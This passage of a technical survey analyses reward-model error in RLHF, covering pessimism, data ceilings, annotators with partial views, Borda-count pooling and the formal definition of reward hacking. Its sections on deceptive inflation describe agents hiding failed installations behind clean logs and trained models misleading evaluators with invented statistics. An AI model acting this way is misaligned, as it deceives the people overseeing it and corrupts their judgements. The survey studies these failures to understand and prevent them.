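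Suppose C is the reference and $f_n = 5/\sqrt{n}$ (the 5 is invented). The coverage factor between D and C is about 1, so with 10,000 comparisons the penalty on D is 0.05 and its score is 0.05. The coverage factor between B and C is $\sqrt{n}$, because only one of the $n$ comparisons is informative about their difference. This factor cancels the decrease in $f_n$, so the penalty on A and B stays at about 5 however large the dataset is. Even when B wins the single comparison, A scores only −3.5, so the policy chooses D. With 1,000 comparisons, the penalty on D would be 0.16 and the policy would choose C, at a loss of 0.1.

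In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times $f_n$ times the best answer's coverage factor. In the example that factor is about 1, so the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no other method improves on this rate by more than a constant factor. If the data cover the best answer poorly, the upper bound still guarantees that the policy does nearly as well as any answer the data cover well.

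All of this depends on the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their example is B. Every score then measures how much an answer is sure to improve on B. C and D now carry the penalty of 5 and A carries almost none, so the policy chooses A or B and loses at least a full point every time, even when the single comparison comes out right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coverage factor of D relative to B is $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. One comparison can't settle whether A and B are better than C and D, so a pessimistic policy stays with the pair that contains its reference. The guarantee is useful only if annotators have made many comparisons that connect the best answer to the reference.

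Pessimism is also hard to apply to real reward models. Zhu and colleagues note in the follow-up that neural networks don't keep rewards within fixed bounds, as the guarantee requires, and that confidence intervals for them are difficult to obtain and take a lot of computation. In their simulation with 60 comparisons of 10 or 20 answers, the pessimistic policy still overoptimized. They suggest unbounded rewards caused this, though they ran only one random seed.

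An ordinary reward model outputs a single number without indicating how uncertain it is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that it should output a probability distribution over rewards. For KL-regularized training, they derive the pessimistic reward $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the distribution is normal with standard deviation $s$, this equals the mean minus $s^2/(2\beta)$. With $s = 1$, the deduction is 0.5 points at $\beta = 1$ and 5 points at $\beta = 0.1$, so uncertain answers are penalized more when a weaker KL penalty lets the policy optimize harder.

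For best-of-N, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each answer's score. The method works if the penalty is small for typical answers from the base policy and large for unusual ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports that ordinary best-of-N gets worse when N grows too large, whereas a pessimistic alternative does not. It also proves that the best reward any such method can reach is limited by how often the base policy gives good answers and how accurate the reward model is, and that extra computation can't remove either limit.

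### When the plain estimate is good enough

The policy that fails in the four-answer example has no KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues regard that penalty as a rough form of pessimism, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the penalty can be enough on its own. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL-regularized policy can raise the probability of an answer by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that the base policy gives 1 time in 10,000 can rise to at most about 2.7 in 10,000, however much the reward model overrates it.

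Their guarantee covers the KL-penalized objective, and it becomes very weak as optimization gets stronger. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, it asks for a number of comparisons proportional to

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta + 1}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The factor multiplying $1/\varepsilon$ is about 120 at $\beta = 1$ and about 80 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. This is an upper bound on the data the method needs, so real training may need far less. Wu and colleagues also multiply the bound by a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the base policy produces a pair of answers than the data contains it. The coefficient is 1 if the pairs match what the base policy would produce. In the four-answer example, it is infinite for any base policy that sometimes gives D, so the two theorems don't conflict.

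Kang (2026) proves an even more optimistic result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Kang looks only at the answer that the reward model ranks first and shows that the expected loss from choosing it falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the compared answers come from the base policy, that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, and that the best answer to every prompt beats every other answer the base policy could give by some fixed margin.

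The margin condition fits language poorly, because rewording a good answer usually gives another that is just as good. Confusing two such answers would do no harm, but the proof still relies on the margin. The speed of the exponential decline also depends on how often the base policy produces the pairs that would expose a mistake. Mistakes about answers it rarely gives could take a very large number of comparisons to expose. Results like these help explain why RLHF works as well as it does with moderate optimization, but they give little reason to expect the same of a policy that has moved far from its base.

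### A ceiling on what M comparisons can buy

The results so far concern particular ways of using the data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much any method could gain from $M$ comparisons. Their simplified version of RLHF has a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (not the sigmoid function of earlier formulas). For a given prompt, each answer is suitable with probability $p$.

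Annotators compare $M$ pairs, which someone has chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The base policy picks a suitable answer without regard to reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy may use the labels in any way it likes before picking a suitable answer. $K$ is the limit on its average KL divergence from the base policy, in nats, and its gain $\Delta$ is its average true reward minus $\mu$. Aouad and colleagues prove that

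$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof handles the two limits separately. The limit from $K$ uses a general inequality: for any function $f$, its average under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the base policy. Let $f$ be $t$ times the reward's distance above $\mu$, for some positive number $t$. Under the base policy the reward is normally distributed, so the logarithm equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

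$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, and $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest bound, $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The overoptimization curves that researchers measured in 2022 begin with the same square-root growth.

The limit from the data starts with a count. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can expect only $\mu$ from one of those. It can beat $\mu$ only by picking an answer that annotators have compared and that also suits the prompt, and on average there are at most $2pM$ of these. Suppose the policy always picked the best of them, and let $Z$ be its gain, or zero if none of them beats $\mu$. The exponential of the largest value can't exceed the sum of all the exponentials, so

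$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(tZ)\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\exp\!\Big(\frac{(t\sigma)^2}{2}\Big).$$

Multiplying the 1 by the exponential as well can only increase the right side. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $tZ$ is at most the logarithm of the left side. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ therefore gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ completes the proof.

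The ceiling comes from how many answers annotators have looked at, and the labels play almost no part in the argument. The argument holds even if the policy knows exactly which of the compared answers is best. The ceiling is therefore the same whether an annotator is always right or makes Bradley-Terry mistakes, and it would be no higher if annotators wrote down the exact true reward of every answer they saw.

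The ceiling rises very slowly because the number of comparisons enters through a logarithm and then a square root. The table uses $p = 0.01$, meaning each answer suits one prompt in a hundred. Its last column gives the N at which best-of-N reaches the largest divergence the data can support, calculated with the usual formula for best-of-N divergence.

| Comparisons | Compared answers that suit a prompt, at most | Data limit, $\log(1+2pM)$ | Ceiling on gain | Matching best-of-N |
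|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ | N ≈ 34 |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ | N ≈ 16,000 |
| 32 million | 640,000 | 13.4 nats | 5.2σ | N ≈ 1.7 million |

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, does not quite double the ceiling. Raising the ceiling by one more standard deviation takes about another 100-fold increase in comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ leaves gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

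The theorem alone predicts that true reward levels off, not that it falls. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come near the ceiling by constructing one whose reward model scores each answer by its expected true reward given the labels. An answer that nobody has compared then gets exactly the average score, so optimization does not push the policy toward it. Real reward models give such answers more or less arbitrary scores, like those of the unseen cells in the toy problem, so optimizing a policy past the data limit can lower its true reward.

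In that construction, annotators compare every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. Each answer takes part in many comparisons, so any random mistakes by annotators average out as the group grows, but the comparisons cover far fewer answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the group has 774 members, of which about 8 suit a given prompt, and the best of 8 is roughly 1.4σ above the mean. The proven ceiling is 4.2σ. The ratio between the two gets closer to 1 as the data grow, but for realistic amounts of data the theorem leaves a wide range for what a well-designed dataset could achieve.

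### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter annotator

Aouad and colleagues then tested whether real reward models follow the same pattern. As the annotator, they used another reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and treated its scores as the true reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and drew 600 answers to each from a small Qwen model. They split the answers to each prompt into 300 pairs, for 300,000 comparisons in all. In the main condition, the annotator always preferred the answer it scored higher.

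They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, applied best-of-N for many values of N, and recorded the highest average true reward it reached. They then fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to these peaks, using ten training-set sizes.

With error-free labels, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80% and a straight line in $M$ only 57%. Replacing best-of-N with the exact KL-regularized solution, approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 answers, gave almost the same results.

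In the noisy condition, they drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The fit became slightly looser, at 95.1% for the smallest reward model and 96.3% for the middle one. The trend held with a third of the labels wrong, but Bradley-Terry mistakes fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where they do the least harm, so flipping a random third of the labels would be a harsher test.

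The experiment is much better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. Over this range of $M$, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are nearly proportional, and a curve in plain $\log M$ did about as well for the smallest reward model (99.0% without noise, and 95.4% with it, slightly better than the square root). The square root did better in the tests for the two larger models with error-free labels. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so their smallest dataset covers just two prompts, and the curve shows the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They also chose the best N by looking at the true reward, which developers can't do, so the peaks show what was attainable with hindsight.

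### Independent rewards and generalization

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent across answers, so learning about one answer gives no information about any other. A comparison can then be reused only if the same answer suits a new prompt, which is what $p$ measures. In the experiment, both the test prompts and their answers were new, so the theorem, read literally, would predict no gain. The reward models did gain, so they must have generalized in a way that the theorem leaves out. Its formula describes the trend well, but the experiment doesn't confirm its explanation of the trend. The true rewards were not quite normally distributed either. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions leaned toward low scores, with fewer outstanding answers than a normal distribution would have.

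*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar model to study how much information a safe objective must contain, and lists the lack of generalization as a limitation. It also proves a version in which outcomes fall into known, independent clusters, and everything in a cluster has the same reward. The same idea applies to the data ceiling. If annotators compare clusters instead of single answers, $M$ comparisons still reach at most $2M$ clusters, and $p$ becomes the chance that a cluster contains something suitable for the prompt. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, generalization within clusters raises the ceiling for 300,000 comparisons only modestly, from 4.2σ to at most 5.2σ.

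Generalization through shared features can help much more. In the four-answer example, the reward model learned the exact advantage of D over C without any comparison involving D. If the true reward depends on a limited number of known features, and the comparisons vary all of them, enough data will determine the score of every possible answer and the ceiling disappears. Zhu and colleagues assume that a reward model extrapolates perfectly along every feature the data cover, while Aouad and colleagues assume that it can't extrapolate at all. Real reward models fall somewhere between these two assumptions, and neither theorem establishes where.

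Aouad and colleagues also bound the gain from a reward model, not how closely it matches the true reward. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but gets the sizes of the gaps between them wrong is a poor copy of the true reward, yet it would work as well as a perfect copy for best-of-N. In their model, a policy with a perfect copy and enough suitable answers could keep gaining as $K$ grew, to about 6.3σ at 20 nats. No policy trained on 300,000 comparisons can gain more than 4.2σ at $p = 0.01$, so no reward model fitted to those comparisons can be a perfect copy, even if the annotator never makes a mistake. We can't tell from the bound whether the remaining errors are random or depend on some feature of the answers.

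## Honest annotators with partial information or different preferences

The errors described so far would disappear with unlimited comparisons from one annotator who sees everything and makes only the random mistakes that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. More data doesn't remove the errors that arise when annotators see only part of what a model did, or when they want different things.

### Judging from an incomplete view

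*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it. Language models that act as agents raise the same problem, since much of their work happens out of users' sight.

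Lang and colleagues model an annotator in this position as someone who forms a belief about what happened and judges by the average reward under that belief. Let $y$ be everything the agent did, $o(y)$ the part that the annotator sees, and $B(y' \mid o(y))$ the probability the annotator gives to the agent's having done $y'$. The observed reward is then

$$r_{\text{obs}}(x,y) = \sum_{y'} B\big(y' \mid o(y)\big)\, r^*(x,y').$$

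The annotator's choices follow Bradley-Terry probabilities based on $r_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $r^*$. As long as the same behavior always looks the same to the annotator, ordinary RLHF recovers $r_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. More comparisons bring the learned reward closer to $r_{\text{obs}}$ but no closer to $r^*$.

Their main example is an agent that installs software, shown here with simpler, invented numbers. A successful installation is worth +1 and a failed one −1. The annotator sees only a log, which is clean after a success and normally contains an error message after a failure. But the agent can run the command in a way that discards error messages. The annotator thinks a clean log indicates an 80% chance of success, and so values it at $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$.

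| What happened | What the annotator sees | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Clean log | 1 | 0.6 |
| Failure, error shown | Error message | −1 | −1 |
| Failure, error hidden | Clean log | −1 | 0.6 |

The two failures are equally bad, but the hidden one scores 1.6 points higher. In a direct comparison, the annotator would choose the hidden failure about 83% of the time, and even a million comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of that rate.

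Hiding errors also removes the incentive to do the work well. Suppose one way of installing the software works 90% of the time and shows its errors, while a careless way works 30% of the time and hides them. The first has a higher average true reward (0.8 versus −0.4), but the second has a higher average learned reward (0.6 versus 0.44). The careless way always produces a clean log, so its learned reward is 0.6 whether or not the installation works.

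This can happen even when the annotator's belief is correct on average. If 80% of the clean logs in the comparison data came from successes, the annotator undervalues each success by 0.4 and overvalues each hidden failure by 1.6, so the errors cancel. Training then makes hidden failures more common, and a belief that was accurate for the base policy becomes too generous. Lang and colleagues show that the average observed reward would equal the average true reward if the annotator knew exactly which policy was acting and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic. Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy wouldn't help unless annotators also learned that clean logs had become less trustworthy.

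### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that goes wrong in this way must do at least one of two things. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average observed reward. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the annotator overestimates what the policy did, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the annotator underestimates it. Then

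$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

An RLHF-trained policy that is optimal for the observed reward but not for the true reward has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than a policy that is optimal for the true reward but not for the observed reward. Its $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore be larger, so the annotator overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises its observed reward and the annotator overestimates it more. They call it overjustification when the annotator underestimates a policy less but its true reward is lower.

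Overjustification is easiest to see in an agent that always succeeds. Its clean log scores only 0.6 because the annotator can't be sure the installation worked. The agent could instead print a long report that proves it worked, but reading the report is a nuisance that lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.8. The report scores 0.8, so training favors it over the clean log even though its true reward is lower. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining past work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

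Neither term implies intent, and the definitions are broader than the names suggest. The careless installer above meets both definitions even though it has justified nothing, because it succeeds less often and so gives the annotator fewer successes to undervalue.

In the original version of the example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points, failure subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts a further penalty. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the annotator can't tell whether the agent never tried or hid a failure. With a penalty of 1 point, hiding a failure scores better than showing it unless the annotator thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

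An annotator's suspicion doesn't always solve the problem. If CUDA has less than a one in three chance of installing correctly, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but ordinary RLHF never teaches it to stop as long as success is possible at all. The agent learns to attempt the installation and hide any failure if the annotator is trusting, and to attempt it openly if the annotator is suspicious, because stopping would then look like a cover-up.

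### Correcting for what the annotator sees

If developers know what annotators believe when they see each log, they can fit the reward model to the annotators' choices with those beliefs taken into account. This sometimes recovers the true reward. In the simple example, the comparisons reveal a gap of 1.6 between a clean log and an error message. Let $s$ be the value of success and $h$ the value of a hidden failure, both measured relative to an open failure. A developer who knows about the 80% belief can write

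$$0.8\,s + 0.2\,h = 1.6.$$

The true values, $s = 2$ and $h = 0$, satisfy this equation, but so do $s = 0$ and $h = 8$. With the second pair, the best policy is to fail and hide it. Both pairs predict exactly the same choices, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity, and prove that the comparisons determine the reward up to a constant only when the ambiguity is zero. They also give a case in which a reward that fits the choices perfectly leads to a worse policy than the one obtained by ignoring the annotator's limited view.

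Extra knowledge about the reward can remove the ambiguity. If developers know that annotators care only about whether the software works, then $h = 0$ and the equation gives $s = 2$. Small mistakes about the belief then do little damage. For example, a developer who assumed 75% instead of 80% would get $s \approx 2.13$. Lang and colleagues prove this in general. In their own second example, about installing a Python package, the total reward is a sum over steps, and annotators see enough of those steps in other runs to determine the rest.

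They tested the correction in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the annotator's choices still left some ambiguity about the reward. The corrected version failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. The reward could therefore wrongly favor discarding errors and still be consistent with all of the annotator's choices.

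Real annotators' beliefs are hard to write down and vary from person to person. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to everything an agent might have done, so they suppose that people judge by a limited set of features, such as whether the software works. The ambiguity disappears if the annotator's beliefs about the things they see vary enough to separate the value of each feature. In the installation example, a clean log and an error message are enough when the only features are working and not working, but not when hiding an error is a third feature with its own value. Developers don't have a list of people's features either, so Lang and Forré propose, but don't test, using a language model's internal representations in its place.

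A less demanding approach adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how reliably annotators can judge. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models fitted this way give more weight to factual accuracy.

### People judging under time limits

The annotators in those experiments were simulated, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter models either to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens or to write programs. They hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering to judge the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run it. Correct judgments earned more pay.

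After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that were correct hardly rose. They also accepted more wrong outputs, as the table shows for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Model of people's verdicts on answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
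| Question answering | Model of preferences from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, the outputs became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

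The question-answering part of Wen and colleagues' method departed from the standard RLHF pipeline they describe. Their list of training data shows that the task-specific reward model received the question, the two options and the answer with its argument, but not the passage. Researchers who later examined the code found that neither reward model received the passage during policy training. The policy received so little of the passage that about 88% of the training questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore improve little besides how convincing the arguments sounded, because the reward models could judge little else and the policy usually couldn't find the right answer.

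The critics reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the original settings, the learned reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose above 70% when they supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. The original decline therefore depended on the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text. They did not rerun the other two setups or repeat the human study.

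Wen and colleagues replied that flawed supervision was part of the design, because people with limited time can't check long texts either. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the models to deceive or deliberately rewarded deception.

The human results are still valid as measurements, because these models did mislead people who were paid to be accurate. The question-answering results show what happens when a reward model can't see the evidence, but they give little indication of how often this happens when it can. The programming result is more reliable. Its reward was a hand-written proxy, but it correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63). The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubted that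 this explained most of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements became more common on one of its benchmarks.

### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

A reward model can also lack information that the annotators have. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information "hidden context", which means anything that affects the annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The most common example is the annotator's identity, because developers usually pool comparisons without identifying who made them.

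Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score. Let $D(z)$ be how often answer $z$ appears in comparisons. The logistic loss is lowest when, for every answer $y$,

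$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

The right side is the Borda count of $y$, and the left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for it. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. If each answer appears equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and with C. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%. C wins 45% against A and none against B, an average of 22.5%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to both B and C.

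| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted rewards reproduce each answer's average win rate, even though every prediction is wrong. The fitted reward of B is about 0.53 points above that of A. If a base policy gives A and B equally often, KL-regularized training with $\beta = 0.1$ makes B about 200 times as likely as A, even though annotators prefer A to B by 55 to 45.

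The ranking also depends on which answers developers include in the comparisons. Without C, A would score higher than B, but B overtakes A once C makes up more than 10% of the compared answers, even though nobody ranks C first. Since these answers usually come from a language model, the scores partly reflect what that model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model can produce many paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase counts as another answer that the others are compared with.

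Developers can change the voting rule without realizing it. According to Halpern and colleagues, many projects reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), and A comes first.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each pair, though the majority is then presumably just that person's vote. If a randomly chosen annotator judged each pair in the example, A would win both of its comparisons only about 30% of the time.

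### Whether the Borda ranking is a mistake

B may well be the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and note the usual criticism that it rewards blandness.

Many people would judge an answer by its average value to all annotators, but comparisons can't reveal this average because they don't show how strongly each annotator prefers one answer. Suppose 55% of annotators value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 45% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average is 0.55 for A and 0.945 for B. If the majority values A at 10 instead, the average for A rises to 5.5, but every annotator still makes the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited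 data.

They illustrate the problem with an imagined chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Low-income users need that information badly. The comparisons record only that most people prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

Borda count ranks answers by average value if each annotator's deviation from the average is random, has the same distribution for every answer, and is independent between answers. Ordinary label noise can satisfy this, but disagreement that affects some answers more than others generally doesn't. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues made a fifth of the options worth either a lot or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. These options had the highest average value, but the learned scores followed the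 Borda count and ranked them well below many safer ones.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using the HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of this dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion applied. The researchers gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one. They also measured how well each reward model predicted annotators' choices in the helpfulness data.

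| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed levels, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over fixed levels, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

They propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, meant to show how much the scores differ between people or between instructions. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and another assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels. This spread should remain even with unlimited data, unlike uncertainty from too few comparisons.

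The distributions did reveal the mixed instructions. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Developers could use a drop like this as a warning even if they had not recorded which instructions each annotator followed.

To make the reward model safer, Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution. Suppose a harmful response has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful response has the higher mean, but the safe one has the higher 1st percentile, at about −0.2 compared with −1.3.

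The improvement came entirely from this caution. With average scores instead, both versions preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only how reward models ranked existing responses and did not train a policy on the new scores. A cautious score also penalizes an answer for being controversial, which makes sense for jailbreaks but less so for questions where people reasonably disagree.

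Pairwise comparisons also limit what any such method can learn about the groups behind a disagreement. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair of three answers. Half of them might rank the answers A, B, C and half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half might rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, which makes A everyone's second choice. Both cases produce the same pairwise results. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden groups requires rankings of at least three answers.

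### In what sense these annotators are unbiased

An annotator with a partial view is unbiased only in a loose sense, but their errors may cancel out across the comparison data, as they can for the clean logs. Even then, every hidden failure scores too high, so the reward error is correlated with a feature of the behavior, and training can exploit that correlation.

Even if each annotator reports their own preferences without bias, a group whose members want different things has no single true reward. Nobody can measure the reward error until someone decides how to weigh people's preferences against one another. The reward model in the example ranks the answers correctly by Borda count but reverses A and B by majority preference. Fitting a reward model to pooled preferences therefore involves choosing how to combine them, even when developers believe they are only estimating a reward.

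Pooling can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note can benefit people under Borda count. In the example, if a little over 35% of all annotators prefer A and falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below 55% and A comes first.

Some disagreement between annotators may not reflect different preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that developers should check whether responses reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

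## Why the shape of the reward error matters

Sparse comparisons, partial views and pooled preferences all make the reward model differ from the true reward. This error may barely affect the policy or may ruin it, and its average size doesn't reliably predict which will happen. The outcome depends more on whether the reward model makes many small errors or a few huge ones, and on whether the answers it scores too high are worse than the rest.

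### When no policy can hack a reward

The strictest result comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They study a proxy, meaning any reward that stands in for the true one. They call the two rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards put in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi'),$$

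where $J$ is a policy's average reward. If no such pair exists, a change that raises the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward, whatever path training takes. They prove that this is almost never the case. On any set that contains some policy together with all its small variations, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all of them exactly as the true reward does.

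A proxy reward can rank individual answers correctly and still be hackable. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. Always choosing B gives an average true reward of 0.5 and an average proxy reward of 0.8. Choosing C 60% of the time and A 40% of the time gives an average of 0.6 on both. Switching from this mixture to always choosing B therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

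The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is linear in the probabilities it gives to answers. A small shift of probability therefore changes the average true reward and the average proxy reward at rates that depend only on the answers' rewards. Unless the two sets of rates are proportional, some shift raises one average and lowers the other. A reward model that scores whole answers avoids this only if its reward equals the true reward times a positive constant, plus a constant for each prompt. This matches the standard for a faithful copy from the start of the report, except that it also allows rescaling, which a change in $\beta$ would cancel.

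The theorem still holds if we exclude unlikely policies and consider only those that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only those that nearly always take the same action.

It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If all three rooms are equally valuable and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot may clean that one room when it could have cleaned the other two. They also prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, which is that the policies must differ from one another in more than one direction. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* still regards the oversight as minor.)

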